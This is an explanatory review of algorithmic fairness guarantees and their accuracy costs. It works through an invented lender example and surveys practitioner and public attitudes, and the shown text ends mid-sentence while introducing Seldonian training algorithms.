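# Fairness guarantees, their accuracy costs, and why practitioners may settle for partial improvement

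## What a fairness guarantee is and why it can cost accuracy

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail. Each system learns from past cases to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. Research on algorithmic fairness studies how these decisions affect different groups and how to make them more even. Much of this research grew out of a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict reoffending. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the news organisation ProPublica found African American offenders twice as likely as white offenders to be labelled high-risk and then not reoffend. Several later papers rejected the charge of bias.

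Practitioners, the people who build, buy or run these systems, have two broad ways to respond to a gap between groups. They can pick a formal definition of fairness and give some assurance that the system meets it, which is a fairness guarantee. Or they can shrink the gap by a measured amount and promise nothing further, which is a partial improvement. Guarantees tend to reduce accuracy, or whatever else the operator cares about, more than partial improvements do, and how much more is largely a matter of arithmetic.

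### Four definitions and one lender

Barr and colleagues found no universal definition of fairness in international technical standards or the scientific literature, and they point out that the EU's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness. The literature does contain a handful of formulas that compare groups, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical lender.

The lender has 2,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B, and a model that gives each applicant's correct probability of repaying. In group A, 600 people have a probability of 0.8 and 400 have 0.3. In group B, 400 people have a probability of 0.8, 100 have 0.45, and 500 have 0.3. The lender approves everyone with a probability above 0.5. D = 1 means an applicant is approved, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and the vertical bar means "given".

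- Demographic parity: each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate, P(D=1 | A) = P(D=1 | B). The lender approves 60% of A and 40% of B, so it misses by 20 points.
- Equal opportunity: among people who truly qualify, each group has the same approval rate, P(D=1 | Y=1, A) = P(D=1 | Y=1, B). The lender approves 80% of the A applicants who would repay and 62% of the B applicants who would.
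- Equalized odds: the true positive rates just described match, and so do the false positive rates, P(D=1 | Y=0, A) = P(D=1 | Y=0, B). Among people who would default, the lender approves 30% in A and 16.5% in B.
- Equal precision: approved people repay at the same rate in each group, P(Y=1 | D=1, A) = P(Y=1 | D=1, B). The figure is 80% in both groups, so the lender satisfies this one exactly.

This one rule therefore fully satisfies one definition of fairness and falls well short of the other three. The definitions also differ in how they treat a perfect predictor. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the people who repay, 60% of A and 51.5% of B, and so would fail demographic parity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies even when the groups repay at different rates, as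 *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) explains. The 2016 paper also proposed equal opportunity, a weaker condition that typically leaves the system more useful. Equal opportunity is also easier to reach, because it needs only a separate cut-off for each group, whereas equalized odds can require a lottery between cut-offs.

### Why the definitions collide

A lender might hope to satisfy everyone by matching all the rates at once. An identity that Chouldechova published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) stands in the way. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who would repay. Let FPR be the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate (the share of would-be repayers whom the lender rejects), and PPV the positive predictive value, another name for precision. Then in every group

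FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Good approvals, which go to applicants who would repay, make up p × (1−FNR) of the group. By the definition of precision, there are (1−PPV)/PPV bad approvals for each good one. Dividing the bad approvals' share of the group by 1−p, the share that would default, gives the false positive rate.

For group A, the false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30. If the lender raised B's true positive rate to A's 80% and held precision at 80%, B's base rate of 51.5% would give a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 21%. Only the base rate p differs between the two calculations, so the false positive rates must differ too. Exact equality of all three rates therefore requires equal base rates or a lender that never approves anyone who would default, as would be the case with perfect prediction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved an equivalent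 result at about the same time for risk scores that mean the same thing in each group. This helps explain why the COMPAS dispute could go on so long. Where recorded reoffending rates differ, a tool with equal precision will generally have unequal error rates, so each side can cite accurate figures.

The result is about exact equality, though, and Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners rarely want that, on the premise that they are comfortable with approximate guarantees. If group B had a precision of 77%, a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 25.4%, it would be within five points of group A on every measure, and the identity would hold. Bell and colleagues derived a formula for the share of all error-rate combinations that remain possible when the three measures are the false positive rate, the false negative rate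 and accuracy. The share is 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε², where γ is the tolerance and ε is the difference in base rates, so a five-point tolerance and a 20-point difference give 75%. With precision in place of accuracy, they had to count by computer over a grid of rates and base rates, and the number of workable combinations rose from 3,640 at zero tolerance to 199,314 at ten points.

These counts may overstate what a lender can achieve, because they reflect only the limits that the identity places on any system. The quality of the lender's predictions usually limits the achievable rates further. To raise B's true positive rate to 80%, for example, this lender would have to approve the whole 0.45 tier and about 157 people from the 0.3 tier, and precision in B would drop to about 63%.

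### Guarantees, and improvement without one

Fairness guarantees vary in strength. The strongest requires the gap to be zero. More often, the operator accepts a tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as satisfying the definition. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) write the tolerance as δ and require the gap to be no larger than δ in either direction. They allow a tolerance because perfect fairness may greatly reduce accuracy.

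Both kinds of promise concern a population, but the lender sees only a sample of it. If the true gap in approval rates is ten points, a new sample of 1,000 applicants from each group could easily have a gap of six points or fourteen. An operator can therefore attach a confidence level to the promise, such as a 95% probability that the true gap is below the tolerance, and some training algorithms use statistical tests to do this. An operator that makes many separate decisions or runs many campaigns can instead promise results for a stated share of cases. A platform might promise to keep the gap under ten points for 90% of advertisements, leaving the other 10% unprotected.

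The same decision rule can produce either a partial improvement or a guarantee. If the lender cuts its approval gap from 20 points to ten and reports the result, it has made a partial improvement. If it also commits to keeping the gap at or below ten points, even when next year's applicants are different, and checks that it does, the same cut-offs provide a guarantee within a tolerance.

Methods for reducing a gap between groups act at one of three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data. Zeng and colleagues propose, for example, duplicating or dropping records until each combination of group and outcome has the right weight. In-processing changes the training itself, by penalizing the gap or weighting errors differently for each group. Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and moves the cut-offs. Methods of all three kinds can shrink a gap on the data at hand, but the stage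 at which a method acts does not by itself guarantee anything about future cases.

The stage at which fairness is imposed affects how easily an operator can change the requirement later. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, imagine a company that releases a large language model under one set of guidelines and faces stricter ones months later. Retraining a model that large may be infeasible, whereas moving a cut-off takes little computation. But such post-processing often loses more accuracy for the same reduction in the gap. Their method trains the model so that later changes of cut-off lose less accuracy, and on four standard datasets it beat plain post-processing on their summary measures of the trade-off.

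### What closing the gap costs

A fairness constraint cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, because it only removes some of the possible rules for sorting the lender's applicants. The most accurate rule that remains may match the best of the original rules, but it cannot beat it. This holds for any fairness definition, as long as the people, the information about them and the labels (the recorded outcomes against which the lender measures accuracy) stay the same.

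The argument applies to a tolerance, which sets a maximum for the gap rather than an exact value. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) plots the lowest achievable loss under both kinds of requirement. When the gap must equal an exact value, the loss first falls as that value grows, then rises once the requirement makes the model more unequal than the data warrant. Raising a maximum, by contrast, never increases the lowest achievable loss.

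The invented lender's most accurate rule is to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.5. This rule makes the right decision for an expected 1,485 of 2,000 applicants, or 74.25%. If the lender also approves the 100 people in B's 0.45 tier, it expects 45 to repay and 55 to default, so it makes ten fewer correct decisions than if it rejected them all. The gap in approval rates falls from 20 points to ten, and accuracy falls to 73.75%. To close the rest of the gap, the lender must approve 100 people from B's 0.3 tier, of whom it expects 30 to repay and 70 to default. It then makes another 40 fewer correct decisions, which lowers accuracy to 71.75%, and approval rates are 60% in both groups. Closing half the gap therefore lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, a fifth of the 2.5 points lost by closing all of it.

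Sakata and Fukuchi proved a general version of this calculation. The difference in accuracy between a looser tolerance and perfect parity comes entirely from the people whose decisions change. Each person is weighted by |2η − 1|, where η is their probability, so the weight grows with distance from even odds. Someone at 0.45 has a weight of 0.1, and someone at 0.3 has a weight of 0.4. The first corrections reduce accuracy only slightly because they change decisions the lender was nearly indifferent about.

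Zeng and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of fairness measures, the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted gap. This means that each equal reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. To see why, suppose the lender tossed a coin for each applicant to choose between its original rule and the parity rule. The gap would be ten points and accuracy 73%, both midway between the values for the two rules. The best rule with a ten-point gap must be at least as accurate, and it reaches 73.75%. The proof covers gaps in approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, because a coin toss between two rules averages these rates. Precision does not average this way, because its denominator, the number of people approved, changes with the rule.

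Convexity guarantees only that closing the first half of the gap loses no more than half of the accuracy lost by closing all of it. In the example, the first half accounted for just a fifth of the loss because some people were near the cut-off. If B's middle hundred had also been at 0.3, closing each half of the gap would have lowered accuracy by two points. The theorem also describes the best possible rules. A model trained in practice may be far from them, and its accuracy loss can follow a different curve.

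Accuracy may not be the right measure of the loss either. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) describes a decision-maker who gains 1 from a good approval and loses 0.5 from a bad one, and who should approve anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of being a good approval. A lender with those payoffs would accept B's 0.45 tier even without a fairness requirement. Closing the remaining ten-point gap would reduce its expected profit by less than 1%, but its accuracy by two points.

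A worse way for the lender to reach parity is to turn away 200 of group A's best applicants. Both groups would then have a 40% approval rate, but accuracy would fall to 68.25% and nobody in group B would be better off. This is called levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. It satisfies the formula for demographic parity just as well as the alternative does.

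In this example, the most accurate way to reach demographic parity avoids levelling down, but only by luck. The most accurate way to satisfy equal opportunity exactly is to approve group B's 0.45 tier and reject about 68 applicants from group A's 0.8 tier, which gives an accuracy of 71.7%. Approving more of group B instead would achieve the same equality, but accuracy would be 70.6% because only three in ten of B's remaining applicants would repay. A practitioner who uses software to find the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity can therefore get levelling down without intending it. Some researchers build a safeguard into the objective. For example, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, whose work *FairPOT* (2025) summarises, look for solutions that do "no unnecessary harm" to any group.

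### The frontier

The best available combinations of fairness and performance form a Pareto frontier, where the operator can improve one only by giving up some of the other. Wilms and Heitz derived the form of the decision rules on this frontier for yes-or-no decisions, across every technical design and every degree of fairness from none to full. Each rule sets a cut-off for each group on the probability of success. In the lending example, the formula of Zeng and colleagues for demographic parity moves the two cut-offs away from 0.5 by equal amounts in opposite directions, reaching 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B at full parity. B's cut-off then equals the score of the 500 applicants in its 0.3 tier, so the lender has to choose 100 of them, presumably by lot.

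Wilms and Heitz measured fairness by how much people gain or lose from a decision, as with a treatment that saves the sick and harms the healthy. In their synthetic example, most of the frontier consisted of rules that selected, from one group, the people with the *lowest* chance of success. A fairness formula can reward picking the wrong people, and a system that optimises it will then pick them even if nobody notices. Wilms and Heitz's theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds.

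Using separate cut-offs for each group may itself count as discrimination in law. Leaving group membership out of the data does not necessarily prevent such cut-offs. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing in-processing method on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The method had no access to the protected attribute, but it came close to applying group-specific cut-offs by using other features that correlate with that attribute.

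The steepness of the frontier depends a good deal on how the operator defines fairness. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) modelled a lender's profit on a German credit dataset under two aims. Rules with group-specific cut-offs kept about 98% of the maximum profit when the aim was to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, but the lender kept less than 75% when the aim was to eliminate the difference in welfare between the groups. Quoting "the cost of fairness" as a single number can therefore be misleading. The choice of aim also matters for levelling down, because making one group poorer can shrink the difference between groups but can never raise the position of the worst-off.

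### When fairness and accuracy rise together

Some teams report making a system both fairer and more accurate. The argument about the shorter list still holds, because it compares the best rule with the best constrained rule. Many systems start away from the frontier, so they can improve in both fairness and accuracy. On the Adult data, Wilms and Heitz trained an ordinary logistic regression on 5,000 records, tried 100 cut-offs for each group, and found combinations with both higher accuracy and a smaller gap than the in-processing method achieved. Part of that method's shortfall was present even at its most accurate setting, where the ideal cut-off is the same for both groups and knowing group membership gives no advantage.

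In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness more widely. They estimate the lowest error that any model could achieve at a given level of unfairness, using only predicted probabilities and group membership. For the invented lender with no fairness constraint, that minimum is 25.75%. Several of the fairness methods they compared had errors well above the minimum even without a fairness constraint, which they interpret as a possible sign of overfitting. A practitioner who adds a fairness method and sees accuracy rise may therefore only have fixed a poorly tuned model. The estimate relies on good probabilities and is difficult to make for small groups. For demographic parity, at a fixed strength of correction, the number of records their method requires to estimate a group's cut-off accurately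 can grow sixteenfold when the group's share of the population halves.

Biased labels are the more troubling case because they make the accuracy figure itself wrong. Suppose the lender's staff logged late payments in group B as defaults, so the records show a 0.45 chance of repaying for the middle hundred, when their real chance is 0.6. Approving them lowers accuracy by half a point according to the records but raises it by a full point in reality. Routine checks would not reveal the problem. In the simulations of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a model trained on biased labels produced scores that matched those labels. In the same work, enforcing demographic parity lowered accuracy slightly under one kind of historical bias in the data and considerably under another, so the size of the apparent loss is a poor guide to whether the correction was justified.

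Collecting more data does not always make a model fairer. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments that removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or flipped some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. Flipping labels reduced fairness considerably more than removing people did. Even when the label bias was weak, the gap in equal opportunity was smaller if the training data left out the disadvantaged group entirely than if it included the group with biased labels.

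## What surveys and interviews say practitioners want

Narrowing a gap between groups usually takes little accuracy at first, but closing the last of it often takes much more, so it matters how much accuracy practitioners are willing to lose. Since 2018, researchers have asked several hundred practitioners about this or closely related questions. Most of those asked directly said they would give up a little accuracy for fairness. But when practitioners describe their own projects, fairness usually comes after performance, deadlines and client requests.

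### How much accuracy they would give up

*From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) provides the most direct figures, from a survey of 73 people at Dutch institutions using machine learning in public-health research. About half were academics, and most of the others were health professionals, data scientists or policymakers. Respondents answered questions about their own work and about an imaginary health app that sends people lifestyle advice. The app's designers find that poorer neighbourhoods receive fewer recommendations than richer ones. The researchers asked whether respondents would make the advice less accurate to ensure equal access for all income groups.

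Of the 72 who answered, 65 (90%) would accept some reduction: 45 (62%) a small one, 16 (22%) a moderate one and four (6%) a significant one. The other seven (10%) would accept none, and nobody chose "severe".

The questionnaire did not define "small", so one respondent may have had half a percentage point in mind and another five points. Its premise was also that the lost accuracy would secure fully equal access, though a small loss may not be enough. The invented lender described earlier could halve its gap in approval rates by giving up half a point of accuracy, but closing the gap took 2.5 points. A respondent whose limit was half a point would have to accept the halved gap or raise the limit, and respondents were not asked which they would do. Much of the case that practitioners prefer partial improvement depends on the inference that guaranteeing full equality may require a larger loss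 of accuracy than the small one they say they would accept.

Respondents also ranked five ways to address the app's bias, with 1 as the top priority. Ensuring that recommendations were "not worse for any income group" came first, with a mean rank of 2.12. Equal recommendations for all income groups came second (2.74), followed by similar advice for people with similar health needs (2.94) and putting the most urgent needs first (3.21). Regular updates to improve fairness over time came last (4.08).

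The winning option could mean that no group should get worse advice than another, which is close to equality itself, or that no group should end up worse off than before, which would rule out levelling down. On the second reading, these researchers would object to an app that reached parity by sending richer neighbourhoods less advice. The questionnaire labelled the option "equity", which does not settle which reading is right.

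Respondents ranked regular updates last of the five options. This is mild evidence against the idea that practitioners like open-ended improvement, since it was the only option that named no particular result. But a team could combine regular updates with any of the other options, and respondents may have ranked them low because they are a routine rather than a goal.

### Where fairness ranks among other goals

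*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners whose work spanned 23 countries. The interviews covered real projects, unlike surveys about an imaginary app, where respondents can agree to lose some accuracy without consequence. One question was how teams weigh fairness against performance, usability and deadlines. Four interviewees treated fairness as a core value, six treated it as negotiable, and 16 left it out of the decision.

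The four in the first group would extend a deadline to address fairness. One of them, an AI consultant, said, "If I cannot guarantee it, I extend deadlines." Among those who treated fairness as negotiable, some asked for more time when a problem was too serious to ignore, while others delivered on schedule and told the client or supervisor which fairness problems remained. One researcher among the 16 who left fairness out called it "the last priority".

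The answers were much the same when the competing goal was a missing product feature. Sixteen interviewees would build the feature first, and five put fairness first or ranked the two equally. Three had never considered fairness, and two said it depended on whether the feature was related to fairness.

These categories are less distinct than the counts suggest, since Boufaied and colleagues cite two interviewees both as negotiating over fairness and as putting performance ahead of it. Several participants worked in areas such as wireless networks and satellite imagery, where a model may make few decisions about people. One described a fairness requirement that a model predict traffic equally well on every type of road. A team that screens loan applicants might give fairness more weight, although the study found no meaningful differences by role, seniority or region.

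A larger survey by Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, had broadly similar results. They recruited 117 practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to compare fairness with six other qualities of a machine-learning system, including accuracy and security. Each respondent answered for whichever of 16 fields of application they knew best. In most fields, the majority considered fairness less important than the other qualities. In medicine and health, they considered it much less important than most of the others. Law was an exception, where respondents considered fairness more important than accuracy.

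The results for individual fields come from very few people. Only 17 respondents answered for economics, politics and law together, and 14 for medicine and the natural sciences. The results for technical fields are more reliable because they come from 65 respondents, who put fairness lower in almost every comparison.

Ferrara and colleagues removed 32 people from their sample who had never worked on a project where fairness was critical. Of the 117 who remained, 86 had already used at least one of the main families of fairness definitions. If even people with this experience rank fairness below accuracy, practitioners in general probably do too.

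Practitioners who rank accuracy higher can still be willing to give some of it up. One respondent, writing about hiring, suggested that organisations could aim for "a certain level of fairness while maintaining a reasonable level of accuracy". Read literally, this means setting a target for fairness and accepting some loss of accuracy.

In the first large study of industry teams, *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. According to Boufaied and colleagues, researchers focused on algorithms that remove bias and on numerical measures of it, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting better data and with auditing systems when they knew little about the demographics of the people involved.

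In a 2025 study, Smith and colleagues interviewed 21 senior practitioners in machine learning, software engineering and user experience. Boufaied and colleagues cite both this study and the Holstein study as reporting that teams improved a fairness measure by changing a model or dataset, but the product became worse to use or stopped doing something it was supposed to do. Accuracy figures may not show these problems.

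### What teams do on their own projects

Guaranteeing fairness and partially improving it both require measuring the gap between groups, which many teams don't do. Of the 26 people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed, only three reported using explicit fairness measures such as demographic parity or equalized odds. Twelve reported limited evaluation or none. As a proxy for fairness, the other 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as overall accuracy or the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate.

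At the invented lender, a team couldn't detect the 20-point gap in approval rates from the accuracy figure, and closing the gap lowers accuracy. A team that used accuracy to measure fairness would conclude that closing the gap had made the system less fair.

Few of the Dutch researchers measured bias either. Altamirano and colleagues found that ten of 73 (14%) used fairness metrics or similar statistical methods. Two-thirds ran sensitivity analyses for underrepresented groups, and about half relied on informal discussion. Asked about one particular project, 33 (45%) said they had not evaluated and mitigated bias at all, and another 20 (27%) said they had done so minimally.

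Monitoring was rarer still. Forty-one of the 73 had neither continuing checks on fairness nor training in bias for the people involved, and 18 had only minimal versions of these. A team can reduce a gap without monitoring, but it can hardly promise that the gap will stay small among next year's patients.

Practitioners who try to reduce bias tend to start with the data. Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, in *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers' Perspective*, collected 28 practices from the research literature and surveyed 155 practitioners about them. Respondents rated each practice on how much it improves fairness, how often they apply it and how much effort it takes. Rating all 28 would have taken too long, so the researchers split the list into three questionnaires, and between 47 and 56 people rated each practice. An algorithm then grouped practices with similar ratings.

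The four practices that respondents applied most often all belong to data preparation. One of them, balancing the training data (for example, by adding records from an underrepresented group), fell in the lowest of the three groups for benefit, though benefit in that group still ranged from average to high. Voria and colleagues suggest that practitioners favour methods that take less effort or are already part of their routine, even when other methods would do more for fairness.

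Effort can be only part of the explanation, because respondents rated post-processing among the most beneficial and least effortful options but reported using it only moderately often. Familiarity fits this pattern better, since data scientists balance datasets for many other reasons. Legal worries about treating groups differently at the point of decision might also discourage teams, but the questionnaire did not cover them.

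The list also included "formal validation", meaning formal strategies to evaluate and improve fairness trade-offs. It is probably the closest item on the list to a guarantee. It was in the lowest group for benefit, and respondents varied widely in how often they used it. Practitioners may therefore see limited value in formal assurances, but the evidence is weak because only about fifty people rated the practice, and they did so from a short description and an example based on COMPAS.

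### The reasons they give

Interviewees repeatedly mentioned clients and managers in the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues. A data science manager said that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized". A software developer had faced no trade-off between fairness and features because nobody had asked for fairness. An engineer said they discussed delays with the client, did not measure fairness, and worried mainly about performance.

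The data science manager was one of the three interviewees who measured fairness. The manager's team used several formal definitions of fairness, Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit and an analysis of the frontier between fairness and accuracy. Yet Boufaied and colleagues count this manager among those who leave fairness out when a deadline is at stake, so knowledge and tools were evidently not enough to protect it.

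If practitioners drop fairness because no client requires it, their conduct is better evidence about the client than about their own preferences. The same engineers might deliver a fairness guarantee if a contract required one and paid for the extra work. Interviews of this kind describe what practitioners do under present incentives, which may differ from what they would do if the choice were theirs.

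The reasons interviewees gave also depended on the question. Deadlines were prominent in their answers about trade-offs, but when asked what makes fairness difficult to identify and apply, only one interviewee named lack of time. Twelve named problems with data, four named unclear definitions or measures, and three named the model's behaviour.

Unclear definitions make guarantees especially difficult, because a team cannot promise to satisfy a definition it has not chosen. One interviewee said fairness meant different things to different members of the team, and another was hearing of the concept for the first time. When Altamirano and colleagues asked for a definition of algorithmic fairness, 29% of respondents described equal treatment, 27% the protection of attributes such as race or sex, and 19% fair outcomes. Asked about their own projects, 58% said fairness was minimally defined or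 not defined at all. A team in this position can still balance its training data and hope that this helps, so teams end up taking partial measures even when none of their members prefer them.

Missing data has a similar effect, because a team that does not know which applicants belong to which group cannot measure the gap between groups or bound it. One engineer in the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues could see only about 40% of the data held by organisations such as banks. Another found too few women and dark-skinned people in the available data, so the company had its own team create and label more.

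Small groups make guarantees harder even when the records are complete. If a lender approves half of its 50 applicants from a minority group, the margin of error on that approval rate is about 14 percentage points in either direction. The lender could not confidently show that the gap in approval rates between groups is under five points, but it could still change its cut-offs in a way that should narrow the gap.

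Ease of use matters too, partly because fairness methods have to compete with tools that engineers already know. Deng and colleagues had practitioners think aloud while using fairness toolkits, then ran an online survey. According to Voria and colleagues, Deng's team identified ways to make the toolkits more usable and more effective. One respondent to Voria and colleagues' own survey thought that training on fair data could improve fairness the most but was also the hardest approach. It meant discarding data the team had used in earlier experiments, so they could no longer compare new results with the old ones.

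Practitioners also have to explain their choices, and Boufaied and colleagues note earlier findings that some ethics-aware algorithms are too complicated to explain to colleagues and clients without a mathematical background. This may favor simple definitions of fairness. In the survey by Ferrara and colleagues, at least 65 of the 117 respondents rated statistical comparisons between groups highly for both clarity and usefulness. Respondents found definitions based on cause and effect harder to understand and apply.

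### What the public wants

People affected by these decisions might want stronger fairness guarantees than the people who build the systems do. The evidence is mixed and depends heavily on what researchers ask affected people to give up.

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) worked with 18 people who had no background in AI. They explained several fairness definitions using a credit-rating model and asked each person how large a difference between groups could be before they would call the model unfair. The average answer was 9.28 percentage points. Two people insisted on zero, and the most lenient allowed 30 points. Most of those who allowed some difference said perfect fairness was impossible in practice.

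The invented lender's original gap of 20 points would exceed the limits set by 16 of the 18 participants. Cutting it to 12 points would be substantial progress but would still exceed the limits of 14. A gap just under ten points would satisfy nine. Because these limits are tolerances, the participants described a loose guarantee rather than an improvement with no target.

A guarantee also has to use the right definition of fairness. None of the 18 participants ranked demographic parity first or second, and only two ranked it third. The most common first choice was conditional statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups among people who are alike in relevant ways, such as employment or credit history. When Luo and colleagues asked three teams of participants to agree on a single definition, all three combined two or more. A bank might therefore go to some expense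 to guarantee demographic parity when few of these participants favored it.

That sample was tiny, and its participants gave up nothing by setting a limit. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States and asked some of them to weigh fairness against accuracy. Each participant considered one of four settings: medical insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages. Those asked about accuracy chose among four systems: one that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct, one with moderate bias and slight inaccuracy, one with slight bias and moderate inaccuracy, and one that favoured nobody but was highly incorrect.

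Most people chose one of the two more accurate but more biased systems, from 68% in hiring to 80% in prison sentencing. Between 37% and 45% chose the strongly biased system, and between 31% and 35% chose the moderately biased one. The remaining 20% to 32% chose one of the two fairest systems.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing complete fairness with partial improvement, because the last option removes the bias entirely and the middle two only reduce it. But removing it greatly reduced accuracy. "Highly incorrect" suggests a much bigger loss than the 2.5 points the invented lender lost under full parity. The study also used bias in hair colour as a stand-in, which lacks the history that makes racial or sexual discrimination so objectionable. People might well accept less accuracy to remove a bias against women or a racial minority.

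People who chose accuracy may still care about fairness, since many participants regarded a wrong prediction as unfair in itself. One wrote that results "in any way incorrect" were unfair all round. Fairness also did better against other goals than it did against accuracy. When the alternative was concealing whose data was used in training, 76% in the hiring setting and 63% in the prison setting put fairness first.

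Members of the public in Bosri and colleagues' study were less willing to give up accuracy than the Dutch public-health researchers. Between 37% and 45% of them chose the system that sacrificed none, compared with 10% of the researchers. The difference may have more to do with the questions than with the people. The researchers considered a health app that disadvantaged poor neighbourhoods, and they could choose a small loss of accuracy. The public considered a bias about hair, and they could see errors increase with every step towards fairness.

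Older experiments also found that people's preferences depend on the setting. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), participants chose among three algorithms with different combinations of accuracy and equality. They gave accuracy more weight when the stakes were high, as in skin cancer screening, than when the stakes were low, as in predicting flu severity.

To study which quantity people want equalized across racial groups, Harrison and colleagues ran a 2020 experiment in which 502 online participants compared pairs of imperfect models for bail decisions. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but no preference was overwhelming, and a sizeable minority strongly preferred the opposite side of each trade-off. The results therefore do not give operators a definition of fairness that the public would accept as settled.

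### How far to trust the answers

All the practitioner figures are self-reported, and none of the researchers watched a team make a decision. Any error is likely to overstate practitioners' concern about fairness, since few people want to appear indifferent to discrimination. Altamirano and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their survey also asked for a work email address, which may have made some respondents less frank, even though the researchers later removed it from the data.

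Self-selection probably biases the results in the same direction. Voria and colleagues' respondents volunteered for a survey that was openly about fairness. Ferrara and colleagues offered payment partly to attract people less interested in the subject, but they also asked people without experience of fairness not to take part.

Both errors make practitioners look more committed to fairness than they are, so the finding that they rank fairness low is probably sound, and its true rank may be even lower. The share who would give up some accuracy for fairness is probably smaller than the reported nine in ten.

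The Dutch survey allows a rough check, because it asked the same people about an imaginary app and about their own projects. Ninety per cent would accept some loss of accuracy in the app, and 73% had done little or nothing about bias in a project of their own. Some of them may have had nothing to fix, as 22% said they had never observed algorithmic bias in their field. But even for the imaginary app, when asked how they would report its bias in a scientific paper, only eight of 72 said they would correct it immediately. Most would suggest further research or propose future improvements.

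The samples are also small. Of the 72 people who answered the accuracy question, 62% accepted a small loss. That figure would have a margin of error of about 11 points if the sample were random, but the researchers recruited people through personal invitations, social media and word of mouth, so the true uncertainty is greater. Altamirano and colleagues treat the percentages as patterns within the sample, not as estimates for the whole field. Interview counts need at least as much caution. Four of the 26 people interviewed treated fairness as a core value, but that number could easily have been two or eight with different recruits.

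Surveys on paid platforms have another weakness, which is that respondents report their own expertise. Ferrara and colleagues discarded 80 of their 197 submissions, and Voria and colleagues discarded 91 of 246. The remaining answers still suggest strong familiarity with the subject. At least 60% of Ferrara and colleagues' respondents reported experience with each of five fairness toolkits. In the survey by Voria and colleagues, no more than about 5% of answers were "I have no idea", even though the list included specialised techniques such as mutation testing, which deliberately changes a system to see whether the tests catch the changes. These figures are hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which only three of 26 people measured fairness explicitly. Either the platforms attracted unusually experienced people or some respondents overstated what they knew.

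### The choice these studies left out

None of these studies asked practitioners to choose between a fairness definition that is guaranteed to hold and an improvement with no guarantee. The claim that they prefer the improvement is inferred from the small accuracy losses most people will accept, the low rank of fairness among their goals, and the popularity of methods that reduce bias without guaranteeing a result. Bell and colleagues' premise that practitioners are comfortable with approximate fairness is also an inference.

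Teams may instead stop at partial improvement because they have no agreed definition of fairness, no demographic data and no client who wants more. Partial improvement would then be a default that clearer rules or better data could change. A few practitioners put fairness first and move their deadlines, so some do want more. The 18 lay participants who set tolerances show that people can find a fairness guarantee attractive even if it isn't strict.

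A survey could separate the two explanations by offering options that sacrifice the same amount of accuracy. For example, a lender's staff could choose between two models that each give up half a point of accuracy. The first is expected to halve the approval gap, but the gap could widen again. The second reduces the gap by less, but comes with a 95% assurance that it will stay below a stated limit. If most chose the first even with a clear definition and complete data, that would be evidence that they really prefer partial improvement.

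## Algorithms that return no model unless fairness is assured

Algorithms that give this kind of 95% assurance already exist. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) described training algorithms that return a model only if it passes a statistical test of fairness. They called these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

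A practitioner who penalises the gap between groups during training has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty, but can't know in advance how large a gap a given weight will leave. Thomas and colleagues argue for guarantees partly because they think it unreasonable to leave this problem to practitioners, many of whom are experts in medicine or lending rather than statistics. With a Seldonian algorithm, the practitioner only has to define unfairness and say how often the algorithm may fail to prevent it. Many teams don't measure the gap between groups, so an algorithm that measures it could help them, provided they have data on group membership.

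### How the test works

The practitioner first writes the fairness condition as a function g, which is above zero when a model is unfair. For demographic parity with a ten-point tolerance, g is the gap in approval rates minus 0.10. The practitioner also chooses δ, which here means the allowed probability of failure, not the tolerance. If a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns when trained on data D, the algorithm must satisfy

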